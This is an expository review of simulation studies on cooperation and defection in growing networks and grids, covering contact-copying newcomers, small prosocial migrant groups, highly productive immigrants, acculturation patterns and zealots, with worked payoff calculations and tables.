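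Dense networks have higher total payoffs because every link between two cooperators adds to the total. They are also more vulnerable, because a defector who inherits many of these links gains more from them than any cooperator does. In a sparse network, cooperators form separate groups, so a defector can ruin one group while newcomers keep copying successful cooperators in the others.

In simulations with b/c = 3 and p = 0.6, the outcome depended mainly on q. At q = 0.6, cooperators formed many separate groups, and switches between all cooperation and all defection were about a hundred times rarer than at q = 0.75, but the members had few contacts and earned little. Cavaliere and colleagues measure prosperity as a percentage of what a fully connected network of cooperators would earn. It was highest at a larger q, close to the value at which switches were most frequent. When q was very high,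 the network behaved almost like a fully mixed population and defectors dominated. The value of p mattered little unless it was close to zero.

A typical run at q = 0.85 has long periods in which well-connected cooperators prosper. Then a defector arrives and attracts imitators. The network stays dense for a while after defectors take over because they inherit the cooperators' links. But defectors earn nothing from each other, so newcomers no longer favour role models with many contacts, and the network breaks into pieces. Recovery begins when a newcomer happens to copy and link to a lone cooperator. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators linked only to each other earn 2 points each, while isolated defectors earn zero. The pair therefore attracts more newcomers, and both the network and cooperation grow again.

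Cavaliere and colleagues also solved the model for very small δ, where payoffs barely affect the choice of role model. For a large network with few strategy changes, cooperators are on average in the majority if

b/c > (3 + 3v + v²) / (2v + v²), where v = N(1 − q)

and N is the number of members. The table applies this condition to a network of 100. It also gives the average number of contacts that their formulas imply for p = 0.6 if payoffs have no influence at all.

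| Chance q of copying each contact | Average number of contacts | b/c that cooperators need |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| 0.75 | 2.3 | 1.04 |
| 0.90 | 5.4 | 1.11 |
| 0.99 | 30 | 2.33 |

The required benefit rises slowly at first and then steeply. In the formula, too, p has no effect on this condition. However, at very small δ cooperators and defectors build almost the same networks, so the formula doesn't reproduce the peak in prosperity at an intermediate q. The conflict between prosperity and stability therefore depends on success noticeably influencing whom newcomers copy.

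### More selective newcomers

In the original model, newcomers copy a role model's contacts blindly. In *Information Cascades and the Collapse of Cooperation*, Yang, Csikász-Nagy and colleagues (2020) let newcomers judge each potential contact using an unreliable signal. Newcomers who accept more cooperators then also accept more defectors. With the error rates in this model, a newcomer who accepts 92% of cooperators also accepts half of the defectors, while one who accepts only 8% of defectors accepts only half of the cooperators.

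The better policy for cooperation depends on how strongly success attracts newcomers. When the attraction was weak (δ = 0.001), cooperation did best if newcomers accepted almost everyone, because links among cooperators outweighed the occasional mistake. When it was strong (δ = 0.1), caution worked better, since a single defector with good contacts quickly found imitators. Yang and colleagues also let newcomers treat an above-average number of contacts as a sign of trustworthiness. This generally reduced cooperation, because once a few people had linked to a defector by mistake, the defector looked popular and later newcomers repeated the mistake.

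Miles, Cavaliere and Yang (2024), in *Aiding the resilience of cooperation through the use of network rankings*, compared several ways for newcomers to choose contacts. For each setting they simulated 1,000 networks of 100 members, let each develop for 10,000 steps and then turned one random member into a defector. When newcomers favoured members with many contacts, the networks became denser and payoffs rose, but cooperators recovered from the defector much less often. Favouring members with few contacts made the networks more resilient but lowered payoffs. A reasonable compromise was to favour members with low "betweenness", who lie on few of the shortest paths between other members.

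This seems to contradict Jeong and Yu, who found that a link to a well-connected resident helps. Two differences between the models could explain it. Jeong and Yu's newcomers have the same number of links with or without the preference, and defectors among them can switch to cooperating when they see a well-connected cooperator earning more. In the model of Miles and colleagues, the preference adds links to the network, and members keep the strategy they joined with, so a well-connected cooperator provides income to defecting contacts but can't convert them.

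In *Cooperation dynamics in dynamical networks with history-based decisions*, Miles and Cavaliere (2022) let newcomers see whom earlier newcomers had accepted or rejected. The networks often had fewer collapses than when newcomers looked only at the number of contacts, but they also had somewhat less cooperation and were more fragmented and less prosperous.

### Warning signs of a collapse

If density makes a cooperative network vulnerable, its members might be able to notice the danger before cooperation fails. In *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks*, Cavaliere, Yang and colleagues (2016) tested this with the model of contact-copying newcomers. They let a network of 100 cooperators develop for 1,000 steps, introduced a single defector and ran the simulation until only one strategy remained. They did this 20,000 times for each value of q.

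Over a wide range of q, the defector almost never took over. Beyond a certain point, the probability of collapse rose steeply, and this rise came at a lower q when success attracted newcomers more strongly. The reverse change was harder, as no value of q guaranteed that a single cooperator would restore cooperation in a network of defectors. Returning q to a safe value after a collapse would therefore not guarantee a recovery.

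As q approached the danger zone, four quantities changed:

| Quantity | Change before collapse |
|---|---|
| Time until the defector and its imitators disappear | Longer |
| Largest number of defectors at any one time | Higher |
| Average number of contacts | Higher |
| Links among cooperators relative to links between cooperators and defectors | Lower |

The slower recovery resembles how lakes and yeast colonies recover from a shock when they are close to a tipping point. Cavaliere and colleagues add that this doesn't prove that their model has a tipping point in the mathematical sense.

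Of the four signs, the average number of contacts had the most consistent trend. But when payoffs had little influence on newcomers, it was misleading until collapse was near, and the ratio of the two kinds of links was generally more accurate. All four signs worked better when payoffs strongly influenced newcomers.

These tests probably overstate how useful the signs would be in practice. The samples include runs in which the defector took over, and for those Cavaliere and colleagues set the speed of recovery to zero and the largest number of defectors to 100. The collapses therefore contribute to two of the trends that are supposed to warn of them. Cavaliere and colleagues also ran thousands of repetitions for each value of q, whereas a real community would see only a few defectors arrive. And observers would need to know who defects, which they concede is daunting. They suggest bacterial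 colonies as a more realistic place to start, since researchers could add cheating cells and measure how long they last.

### Growth through defecting newcomers

In the models so far, defectors were a minority of arrivals. In *Building Cooperative Networks*, Gomez Portillo (2012) simulates a cooperative network that grows to 10,000 members, where everyone who joins starts as a defector. Newcomers link mostly to well-connected members, and nobody dies. As in Jeong and Yu's model, members compare their payoff with that of a random contact and may copy the contact's strategy if it earned more.

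A small case shows how such a network can survive. Suppose a defector arrives with one link, to a cooperator who already has k cooperating contacts. The defector earns b. The cooperator earns kb from the old contacts and pays c for each of k + 1 links. The cooperator earns more if

b/c > (k + 1) / (k − 1).

The ratio b/c has to exceed 3 with two earlier contacts, but only 1.5 with five and 1.2 with eleven. If the cooperator earns more, the newcomer eventually converts unless the next defector arrives first. Newcomers who start at the edge of the network and link to its best-connected members are therefore relatively easy to convert.

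In the full simulations, newcomers made several links at once, and cooperation survived if b/c was above about 2.9. The threshold was much lower when links formed one at a time, about 1.3 in the densest networks. A defector with a single link can exploit only one person, and may switch to cooperating before forming more links. The network also needs a core of cooperators before defectors arrive. At b/c = 3.5, about 100 cooperators were enough when newcomers made all their links at once, and about 20 when links formed one at a time.

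All this requires slow growth. In most of the simulations, the network grew by 0.1% between rounds of imitation, or ten newcomers for a community of 10,000. The results were much the same up to 1%. At some higher rate, which Gomez Portillo doesn't specify, more defectors enter in each round than convert, and cooperation then fails however large the benefit is. Fully mixed populations have critical arrival rates for the same reason.

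### How much depends on structure

Jeong and Yu, like Cavaliere and colleagues, conclude that a community of only cooperators can be fragile because of who is linked to whom, but the two groups mean different things by "fragile". In Jeong and Yu's simulations, the deaths outnumber the few defectors who cause them, but the survivors cooperate. In the networks of Cavaliere and colleagues, the population stays at 100 while cooperation disappears, sometimes for a long time.

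Jeong and Yu's result depends on their death rule. If nobody died, χ would be 1 by definition, however many residents started to defect. The rule also limits how far defection can go, because defectors starve when they run out of cooperators to exploit. *Emergence of cooperation with self-organized criticality* (2010) uses a harsher rule, in which the poorest member dies, sometimes along with neighbours, and new members replace them. Cooperation still emerged across a wide range of rates of chain deaths. So deaths among the poor can help cooperators as a group, even though some of those who die are cooperators.

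The wider claim about structure doesn't depend on a minimum payoff, since dense networks also collapse in the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, where members leave at random. Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross (2009), in *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks*, found a similar pattern of long periods of strong cooperation interrupted by sudden episodes of defection in a network whose links change in response to members' strategies. Position matters on fixed networks too. Yang, Cavaliere and colleagues (2020), in *Ranking the invasions of cheaters in structured populations*, looked for the defectors whose positions contribute most to a collapse.

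Random linking isn't essential either, since newcomers who copy a role model's contacts are far from linking at random. But the way newcomers link strongly affects how fragile the community becomes. In Jeong and Yu's model, redirecting just one link per newcomer raised the number of people the society could absorb. In the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, lowering q from 0.75 to 0.6 made collapses a hundred times rarer, with no change in the newcomers' willingness to cooperate.

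In these models, structure determines how much a defector can earn and how many people will follow, but cooperation doesn't end unless a defector appears. The evidence is strongest for density, which Cavaliere and colleagues varied directly through q. Jeong and Yu's 7.5% limit may be another effect of density, because their newcomers also add links. One test would be to give an all-resident society 7% more links and then introduce the same 20 defectors. If as many people died, the extra links would be the cause, and newcomers who arrived with fewer links might do no harm.

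## Simulations of cooperative newcomers among defectors

A community may keep defecting because its first cooperators are too few and too scattered to get cooperation started, even though it could last once it began. In the simulations below, three ordinary cooperators who arrive once can be enough to start it, as long as they are linked to one another. A community may also keep defecting because cooperation brings so little benefit that it would die out again even if most people took it up. In the simulations of this case, the newcomers have to be much more productive than the residents and keep coming.

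### Three linked cooperators

Miller and Knowles (2016), in *Global Network Cooperation Catalysed by a Small Prosocial Migrant Clique*, simulated networks of up to 1,000 members with about four contacts each. Every member hosts a public goods game with their contacts, so someone with four contacts plays in five games per generation. A cooperator contributes one unit to each game. Each member then looks at one random contact and may copy that contact's strategy if the contact earned more.

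Groups differ in size, so Miller and Knowles express the reward as η, the multiplication factor r divided by the average group size of five. An η of 0.8 means r is 4. In a group of average size, a player gets back only part of its own contribution as long as η is below 1.

Some of the networks had 1,000 members from the start, all of them defectors. Others started with three defectors and added ten members per generation, who cooperated or defected at random, until the networks were full at about generation 100. At generation 300, three cooperators arrived. They were all linked to one another, and one was also linked to two random members of the network. Miller and Knowles ran each setting 25 times, for 20,000 generations each time.

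In the networks that started with 1,000 defectors, the newcomers' strategy spread widely if η was above about 0.7 (r = 3.5). In the networks that had grown from three defectors, about 0.6 (r = 3) was enough. The newcomers made up only 0.3% of the population, and in a fully mixed population playing the same game they would have disappeared. The comparison without newcomers is less informative for the networks that started with 1,000 defectors, where cooperation stayed at zero because nobody had a cooperator to copy.

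In other simulations, Miller and Knowles also removed 2.5% of the members whenever the network was full. They chose each one by drawing about ten members at random and picking the one who had earned least. New members with random strategies then replaced them, each linked to two random members. The table shows the results at η = 0.8 for networks that started with 1,000 defectors. Networks that had grown from three defectors showed the same pattern.

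| | Outcome of the 25 runs |
|---|---|
| Removal only | Most turned cooperative, at very different times but to similar levels |
| Newcomers only | Cooperation rose, but to very different levels |
| Both | All turned cooperative within 200 generations of the arrival, to similar levels |

The pattern was also the same when new members preferred well-connected or high-earning contacts instead of linking at random.

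### Why a single newcomer fails

Miller and Knowles then tried smaller groups, again at η = 0.8. Two linked cooperators, only one of which had a link to the network, did almost as well as three, although with removal one or two of the 25 runs occasionally took longer. A single cooperator, with either one link or two, did not have the effect that these groups had.

Miller and Knowles attribute the difference to the "back-up" that the other newcomers provide. These newcomers initially have no contacts in the network, so defectors cannot exploit them directly and they have only cooperators to copy. Their contributions raise the income of the newcomer who has contacts in the network, and the residents copy that newcomer.

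The rules of the game are enough to work out the first round. Suppose that r = 4 and that each resident the newcomers link to has four other contacts, all defectors.

| Newcomers | Connected newcomer earns | Defecting contact earns |
|---|---|---|
| One, with two links | −0.33 | 2.00 |
| Two, with one link | 4.33 | 3.33 |
| Three, with two links | 6.73 | 3.07 |

With three newcomers, the connected one earns 3 points in each of the two games the other newcomers host, because everybody in those games contributes. The connected newcomer also earns 1.4 in their own game and loses 0.33 in each of the games the two defectors host. A defecting contact takes part in only two games with any contributions. A lone newcomer has no games hosted by other newcomers to earn from, and ends up with fewer points than the defectors they are supposed to convince.

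By the same calculation, the connected newcomer in a group of three is ahead whenever η exceeds 0.46. Cooperation spread only above 0.6 or 0.7, so winning the first convert can't be the main obstacle. Converts further inside the network have defectors on several sides and no support. Miller and Knowles say they found it hard to determine how cooperation spreads after the first step.

Defectors gain nothing from arriving as a group. *A Minimal Model for the Emergence of Cooperation in Randomly Growing Networks* (Miller and Knowles, 2015) illustrates this with a weak prisoner's dilemma in which b = 2 and everyone has four contacts. If two of a player's four contacts cooperate, the player earns 2 points by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If cooperators and defectors interact only with their own type, a cooperator earns 4 points and a defector earns none.

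The small size of the newcomers' own groups also helps them. In a game among three people with r = 4, each unit contributed returns 1.33 to the contributor. Each of the two back-up newcomers contributes 3 units in total and gets 3.47 back from their own contributions alone, so they have no reason to defect. Small groups are also common in the random networks. About a quarter of the members have at most two contacts, so at r = 4 a contribution to the games they host returns more than was put in. The dilemma at η = 0.8 is therefore milder than the average suggests. This can't explain the whole result, though, because in the networks grown from three defectors, cooperation spread at values of η not far above 0.6, where a back-up newcomer gets back only about 2.6 of the 3 units.

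### What removing the poorest members adds

In *The Emergence of Cooperation in Public Goods Games on Randomly Growing Dynamic Networks* (2016), Miller and Knowles compare a network that has grown from defectors to a coral reef, which is dead inside and alive only at the edge. The defectors inside earn nothing because all their contacts defect, but they don't switch to cooperating because a lone cooperator who joins them earns even less. Those at the edge exploit each cooperator who joins, and the cooperator soon copies them. Some of these networks remained mostly defecting even at η = 1, where a contributor to a group of average size gets back as much as it contributes.

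Core members who earn nothing are the most likely to be removed, and their links disappear with them. Their replacements connect elsewhere, and about half of these newcomers cooperate.

Miller and Knowles first tested this idea with the prisoner's dilemma. *Population Fluctuation Promotes Cooperation in Networks* (2014) includes ten runs, with b = 2.2, in which networks grew from three defectors. Defectors took over in all ten when no members were removed, but all ten turned cooperative when some were. Removing 2.5% or 5% of members at a time worked best, because larger cuts risked deleting successful, well-connected members too.

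A control simulation removed random members instead of the poorest. Networks grown from defectors still became more cooperative than without removal, but less so than when the poorest were removed. Some of the benefit therefore comes from turnover itself, which brings in new cooperators and new links. The control does not fully isolate turnover, because its new members preferred to link to high earners.

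In several thousand runs, Miller and Knowles never saw a network return to widespread defection after cooperation had become established. But in the model of Cavaliere and colleagues, networks collapse repeatedly. Members leave regardless of what they earn, and newcomers who copy a successful defector also take over many of the defector's contacts. In Miller and Knowles's model, defectors who have run out of cooperators to exploit are likely to be among the next to leave.

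These results also help explain why removal and a linked group work so well together. With removal alone, the network receives about five new cooperators per generation, but they arrive separately and have to find one another by chance. In some runs, this still had not happened after 20,000 generations. Three linked cooperators do not have to find one another first.

Cooperation can take longer to spread when newcomers prefer to link to successful residents. In networks that had grown from defectors, Miller and Knowles found more cooperation with random linking than with a preference for high earners, as long as b was below 1.3 and nobody was removed. The high earners were the defecting founders, so the preference linked new cooperators to defectors. By contrast, Jeong and Yu's newcomers benefited from a link to a well-connected resident because almost all the residents they joined were cooperators.

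### More productive newcomers on a grid

In *Moderate immigration may promote a peak of cooperation among natives*, Lütz, Amaral and Wardil studied the second case, in which cooperation can't survive by itself. Their simulated community occupies a 100 by 100 grid. Each person plays five public goods games, one centred on themselves and one centred on each of their four neighbours.

The newcomers are either defectors or efficient cooperators. An efficient cooperator contributes one unit to each game, like any other cooperator, but the unit is multiplied by αr instead of r. In the village with the irrigation channel, an efficient cooperator would clear three times as much in a day as the others. Residents can copy the decision to contribute but not the skill, so a resident who imitates an efficient cooperator becomes an ordinary cooperator.

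Lütz and colleagues give the rates of these events in their follow-up on acculturation. In each time step, each person has on average one chance to copy a neighbour, and about one person in a thousand dies. A vacant site then receives either a neighbour's child or a newcomer, and the grid stays about 99.5% full. Since people have about a thousand chances to change strategy in a lifetime, the strategy they inherited should matter little. Counting newcomers' children as residents therefore probably distorts the results less than one might expect.

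Without arrivals, cooperation dies out if r is below 3.4. At r = 3, arrivals restored cooperation among the residents, even when most newcomers were defectors. The follow-up's conclusions were the same under the Fermi rule, which lets people copy a poorer neighbour by mistake.

This cooperation would not outlast the arrivals. Efficient cooperators live for about 1,000 steps, and their children are ordinary cooperators. Once the last efficient cooperator has died, the community again has r = 3 and no newcomers, and cooperation disappears whatever share of residents cooperate at that point. Miller and Knowles needed only one arrival because cooperation could sustain itself in their networks once it had spread.

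### How productive the newcomers have to be

Consider an efficient cooperator who arrives alone among defectors, with r = 3. In each of the five games, the one unit they pay in becomes 3α units, and each of the five players receives 0.6α. Over all five games, the newcomer receives 3α and pays 5, which leaves

3α − 5.

A defecting neighbour takes part in only two of these games, their own and the newcomer's, and pays nothing. The neighbour therefore earns 1.2α. The newcomer is ahead if 3α − 5 > 1.2α, or

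α > 5/1.8 ≈ 2.78,

which is the threshold that Lütz and colleagues give. At α = 2.5, the newcomer earns 2.5 points and the neighbour 3. At α = 3, the newcomer earns 4 and the neighbour 3.6.

Both here and in the networks of Miller and Knowles, the newcomer gets ahead through games that don't involve the defecting neighbour. In the networks, the income from those games comes mostly from other newcomers, while on the grid it comes from the newcomer's own productivity. A resident's day of work produces three days' worth of water, but a newcomer's must produce more than eight days' worth for the newcomer to get ahead.

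For other values of r, the condition is that αr exceeds 8.33. At r = 1.5, α would have to be above 5.6, but the follow-up uses α = 4. Efficient cooperators can then get ahead only with each other's help:

| Efficient cooperators among defectors (r = 1.5, α = 4) | Each earns | Best-placed defecting neighbour earns |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Two side by side | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Four in a square | 8.2 | 6.0 |

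This fits what Lütz and colleagues observed at r = 1.5. When newcomers could copy anyone and the arrival rate was low, residents hardly cooperated, and many efficient cooperators copied the defectors around them. As the arrival rate increased, efficient cooperators more often became neighbours, and cooperation among residents rose suddenly.

### Why moderate arrival rates work best

Among residents, cooperation first rises with the arrival rate μ and then falls. At low rates, too few efficient cooperators arrive to serve as examples. Lütz and colleagues attribute the fall to competition for space.

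The rules of the model show how strong this competition is. In each step, a vacant site receives a child with a probability of about β and a newcomer with a probability of about μ. Residents and newcomers die at the same rate, so the share of residents in the population settles at

β / (β + μ).

With β = 0.2, as in the follow-up, this gives the following shares. The last column assumes that 90% of residents cooperate at every arrival rate.

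| Arrival rate μ | Residents as a share of everyone | Cooperating residents as a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 72% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 45% |
| 0.50 | 29% | 26% |

The values in the last column, which correspond to the density that Lütz and colleagues plot, fall by almost two thirds, although the residents are as willing to cooperate as before. Measured as a share of residents, cooperation might peak later or not at all.

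Crowding may also work less directly. In the follow-up, resident cooperators lived mainly along the borders of clusters of efficient cooperators, where they benefited from the newcomers' contributions. At r = 1.5, the number of clusters began to fall once μ passed about 0.2, while their average size kept growing. The clusters were merging, which left less border for resident cooperators.

"Moderate" here means moderate relative to births. At μ = 0.05, only about two newcomers arrive per step on a grid of 10,000 sites, but they make up a fifth of all new members. In a community with fewer births, the same number of newcomers would fill a larger share of the places.

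### Do efficient cooperators face a dilemma?

In a full group of five with r = 3, an efficient cooperator gets back 0.6α for each unit contributed. If α is above 1.67, this is more than one unit, so the cooperator gains by contributing, whatever the others do. At the threshold of 2.78, the newcomer gets back 1.67 units for each unit contributed, and therefore sacrifices nothing and faces no prisoner's dilemma. This is a serious objection to a model of how cooperation spreads, because the newcomers who start it are doing what is best for themselves.

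*Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) shows that when group members have different multipliers, whether a player gains by contributing depends only on that player's own multiplier. An ordinary resident on the grid loses 0.4 per unit contributed, while an efficient cooperator at the threshold gains 0.67.

Lütz and colleagues reply that a defector still earns more than an efficient cooperator within any single game. This is true because both receive the same share and only the cooperator contributes. It matters because players in the model copy those who earn more, without working out what they would earn by switching.

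Imitation can eliminate behaviour that raises a player's own payoff. Flores, Amaral and colleagues (2022), in *Cooperation in regular lattices*, use the term "weak altruism" for contributing when the multiplication factor is larger than the group size. In one of their simulations, players had new random group members each time, but any two players who compared payoffs belonged to each other's group. Cooperation died out even though contributors got back more than they put in. A lone efficient cooperator with α between 1.67 and 2.78 is in a similar position, because it gains by contributing but a defecting neighbour earns more.

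Above 2.78, the reply matters much less. People on the grid compare their totals from all five games, and even a lone efficient cooperator has a higher total than the defectors next to it. Such a newcomer has no individual incentive to defect and no richer neighbour to copy.

The evidence mostly suggests that a good example is not enough without the extra productivity, which makes the model harder to defend. Cardillo and Masuda (2019), in *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, added members who always cooperate but are no more productive than anyone else. In a fully mixed population of 10,000 playing a prisoner's dilemma, these "zealots" had little effect on the others, even when they made up half the population. In networks where a few members had very many contacts, they had a considerable effect once they exceeded about a quarter of the population, but only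 when each member's payoffs were added up over all contacts instead of averaged. Lütz and colleagues likewise found that, on the grid, resident cooperators survived at r = 3 only if the newcomers' efficiency was above a minimum.

The residents, however, do face a dilemma, because an ordinary cooperator loses 2 units per step over five full games, whatever the newcomers do. Since Lütz and colleagues measure cooperation among residents, the objection does not make their result trivial.

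Whether residents start to cooperate depends heavily on the imitation rule. Suppose a resident defects next to a lone newcomer, an efficient cooperator with α = 4. The resident earns 4.8 points, sees the newcomer earn 7, and may start to contribute. A resident who does so then earns only 2.8, because the newcomer's 7 points came from a skill that the resident can't copy. Highly productive newcomers can therefore make residents more cooperative if the residents copy successful people without asking what made them successful. Residents who considered only their own returns, as the players in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* do, would have no more reason to contribute after the newcomers arrived than before.

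## Simulations in which newcomers learn differently

In most of the models so far, newcomers copy other people by the same rule as residents. Whether copying helps cooperation depends on what newcomers can learn from those around them. A defector who joins a community of prosperous cooperators may start to cooperate, while a cooperator who joins prosperous defectors may stop.

Two earlier examples from fully mixed populations show both effects. In the one-shot example, cooperating costs 0.1, newcomers replace 5% of the population per unit of time, and half of them cooperate. In the repeated example, a community of tit-for-tat players takes in only defectors, at an arrival rate m/k of 0.12. Nobody is born in either example, so former newcomers eventually make up the whole community. The table shows the level at which cooperation then settles if they learn more slowly or more quickly than in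 the original calculation.

| How fast newcomers learn | One-shot game | Repeated game |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 50% | 0% |
| Half the normal speed | 29% | 0% |
| Normal speed | 19% | 80% |
| Twice the normal speed | 11% | 92% |

In the one-shot game, players can learn only that defection earns more, so cooperation does best if newcomers learn nothing. In the repeated game, tit for tat earns more than defection as long as enough people play it, and defecting newcomers adopt it. But if newcomers learn at less than three quarters of the normal speed, defectors arrive faster than they switch to tit for tat, and cooperation collapses.

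### Four patterns of learning

The acculturation model of Lütz and colleagues uses the same grid as their earlier study, and equal numbers of efficient cooperators and defectors arrive on it. Newcomers copy residents and one another under integration, only residents under assimilation, only one another under separation, and nobody under marginalization.

A newcomer who copies an efficient cooperator also acquires the skill, which a resident can't. The rules therefore allow different conversions in each setting:

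| Setting | A defecting newcomer can become | An efficient cooperator can become |
|---|---|---|
| Integration | An efficient or ordinary cooperator | A defector or ordinary cooperator |
| Separation | An efficient cooperator | A defector |
| Assimilation | An ordinary cooperator | A defector or ordinary cooperator |
| Marginalization | Nothing else | Nothing else |

Lütz and colleagues ran each simulation 100 times. They let the population settle for at least 10,000 steps and then averaged the results over the last 1,000. Four fifths of the original residents cooperated at the start, but the starting mix did not affect the population's final state.

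When the multiplication factor r was below 3.4, residents cooperated more in all four settings than in a community without arrivals. Even marginalization helped, because residents could still follow the newcomers' example. Lütz and colleagues write that cooperation survives without arrivals only if r is at most 3.4, but they must mean at least 3.4, because they add that arrivals allow it to survive at lower values. *Moderate immigration may promote a peak of cooperation among natives* also reports that cooperation without arrivals dies out below 3.4.

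### Copying other newcomers

Over most of the range of r, residents cooperated more under integration and separation, where newcomers copy one another, than under assimilation and marginalization. At r = 3, cooperators were also in the majority over a wider range of arrival rates and efficiencies under integration and separation.

Lütz and colleagues attribute the difference to where people live on the grid. When newcomers copied one another, efficient cooperators formed large clusters, often with cooperating residents around the edge. When they didn't, efficient cooperators stayed scattered among defectors at every parameter value tested. A cluster grows when a defecting newcomer beside it copies one of its efficient cooperators. Under assimilation and marginalization, that newcomer can never become efficient.

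The payoffs show why such a cluster helps residents cooperate. Suppose r = 1.5 and α = 4, the cluster has a long straight edge, and only one resident along this edge cooperates.

| Person | Earns |
|---|---|
| Efficient cooperator next to the cooperating resident | 17.2 |
| Defecting resident on either side of the cooperating resident | 9.0 |
| Cooperating resident | 4.9 |
| Defecting resident one row further from the cluster | 1.8 |

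The cooperating resident earns less than the defectors on either side and may copy them. But those defectors are also next to efficient cooperators, who earn 17.2, and may copy them. Copying is more likely when the payoff gap is larger, and an efficient cooperator earns 8.2 more than a defector, twice the 4.1 by which a defector out-earns the cooperating resident. Defectors in the row behind earn less than the cooperating resident, so they can also start to cooperate. As a result, cooperators and defectors keep replacing one another along the edge. A resident who cooperates alone, far from any cluster, has no efficient cooperators nearby for the surrounding defectors to copy.

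If a defecting newcomer lived at the edge instead, conversion would be more likely to last. Among only defecting residents, such a newcomer earns 8.4 by defecting and 9.4 after becoming an efficient cooperator. A resident in the same place would drop from 8.4 to 4.9 by switching to cooperation.

The benefit of copying other newcomers therefore depends on the assumption that a skill can pass between newcomers but not from newcomers to residents. Without that assumption, a defecting newcomer could learn at least as much from a cooperating resident as from another newcomer. Lütz and colleagues conclude that societies should pay attention to how immigrants interact among themselves, so that they don't lose a valuable culture of cooperation. This conclusion applies to newcomers who bring such a skill. They did not simulate groups that differ from residents only in their share of cooperators.

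This effect is also limited to one generation in the model, because newcomers' children never inherit the extra productivity. Lütz and colleagues cite evidence that people born in the host society adopt its culture faster than people born abroad, but in the model the change is complete at birth. If children inherited some of the extra productivity, clusters could presumably grow through births as well as through arrivals and conversions.

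### Copying residents

Whether newcomers copied residents mattered less, but it determined which setting came out on top. Lütz and colleagues found these reversals:

| Comparison | Below this value | Above this value |
|---|---|---|
| Separation and integration, at an arrival rate of 0.05 | Separation is better for r below 2.01 | Integration is better |
| Marginalization and assimilation, at an arrival rate of 0.05 | Marginalization is better for r below 3 | Assimilation is better |
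| Separation and integration, at r = 1.5 | Separation is better for arrival rates below 0.206 | Integration is better |

In every row, newcomers do better ignoring residents when conditions are bad for cooperation and copying them when conditions improve. The differences can be large. For example, at an arrival rate of 0.05 and r below 2.01, cooperating residents almost disappeared under integration.

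When cooperation brings little benefit, most residents defect, and a newcomer who copies them is likely to learn to defect. At an arrival rate of 0.05, most of the people nearby can influence an efficient cooperator who can copy residents, while about a fifth of them can influence one who copies only newcomers.

At r = 1.5 and α = 4, a lone efficient cooperator earns 1.4 points less than each of its defecting neighbours. Under the imitation rule of Lütz and colleagues, the chance of copying a neighbour is the difference in payoff divided by the largest difference possible, which is about 28.5 here. The cooperator therefore has about a 5% chance of switching at each step, and starts to defect after roughly 20 steps. A newcomer that can't copy residents, and has only residents as neighbours, keeps cooperating until it dies, after 1,000 steps on average. That gives other efficient cooperators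 much more time to arrive next to it. In line with this, Lütz and colleagues found that residents could sustain cooperation at a slightly lower α when newcomers didn't copy them.

At higher arrival rates, efficient cooperators have more neighbours of their own kind, and more residents cooperate along the edges of their clusters. Newcomers who ignore residents then hinder the spread of cooperation in two ways. A defecting newcomer can't learn from a cooperating resident next to it. The newcomer may also stand between that resident and a defecting resident, which prevents the cooperator from influencing the defector. Integration removes both obstacles.

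Lütz and colleagues give the arrival rate at which integration overtakes separation as 2.06 in some places and 0.206 in another, but only 0.206 makes sense. In their simulations, the chance that a newcomer fills a selected vacant site is the arrival rate divided by the share of occupied sites, up to a maximum of 1. Since the grid is almost full, the chance reaches this maximum at an arrival rate of about 1, so raising the rate to 2.06 would have no further effect. The lower figure also fits their statement that the reversal happens near the arrival rate at which the clusters begin to merge, about 0.2.

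The reversal also occurs where newcomers make up half the population. Lütz and colleagues don't discuss this, and it may be a coincidence. Running the model with a different birth rate would show whether the reversal moves with the newcomers' share.

Lütz and colleagues studied only the four extreme cases, in which newcomers either always or never copy a given group, and all newcomers in a simulation follow the same pattern. Intermediate cases would be useful to study, because newcomers who copied residents only occasionally might keep most of the protection that separation gives efficient cooperators, while still allowing some defectors to learn from cooperating residents.

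### Average payoffs

People did not always earn most in the setting where residents cooperated most. At r = 1.5, the average payoff in the whole population was highest under separation for most arrival rates, including rates above 0.206, where more residents cooperated under integration. At low arrival rates, the average payoff was highest under marginalization.

The difference in productivity explains much of this. At r = 1.5, each unit from an ordinary cooperator adds a net 0.5 points to the group's total. With α = 4, a unit from an efficient cooperator adds 5. Over five full games, the totals are 2.5 and 25 points per step, so ten residents have to start cooperating to make up for one efficient cooperator who stops. Lütz and colleagues found that separation maintained a larger share of efficient cooperators than integration did at every arrival rate.

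Marginalization has the advantage at low arrival rates because nobody can persuade an efficient cooperator to defect under it. At an arrival rate of 0.05, efficient cooperators therefore make up a tenth of the population, and their contributions alone add about 2.5 points per person per step. This protection matters less at higher arrival rates, because efficient cooperators under separation and integration can then form clusters and persuade defecting newcomers to cooperate.

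Average payoff is a poor measure of how much residents gain. Most cooperators at r = 1.5 are newcomers, and Lütz and colleagues note that the benefits go mainly to their neighbors. Since the average includes the newcomers' own earnings, it could rise even if most residents earned no more than before. At higher values of r, average payoffs under separation and integration were closer. Ordinary cooperators also contribute more at these values. An efficient cooperator adds 5.5 times as much as an ordinary one at r = 3, compared with ten times at r = 1.5.

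### Newcomers who never change

Under marginalization, every newcomer is a zealot who either always cooperates or always defects. Zealots show what happens when newcomers influence others but do not learn themselves.

Cardillo and Masuda studied zealous cooperators who belonged to a fixed population instead of arriving over time. These cooperators had a weak effect under full mixing. A short calculation shows why the same could be true of arrivals, and when it might not be.

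In a fully mixed one-shot game, defectors always earn more than cooperators. If people copy only those who earn more, nobody copies a zealot. Zealots slow the spread of defection a little, because learners sometimes compare themselves with a zealot instead of a defector, but all the learners eventually defect.

The outcome changes if people sometimes copy a poorer person by mistake, as they do under the Fermi rule. Let z be the share of zealous cooperators, d the defectors' lead in points and K the amount of noise. The share of cooperators among the learners then settles at

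z / [(1 − z)(exp(d/K) − 1)],

or at 100% if this expression exceeds 1. With K = 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Zealous cooperators in the population | Learners who cooperate if defectors lead by 1 point | If defectors lead by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 24% |
| 10% | 2% | 50% |
| 20% | 4% | 100% |
| 50% | 16% | 100% |

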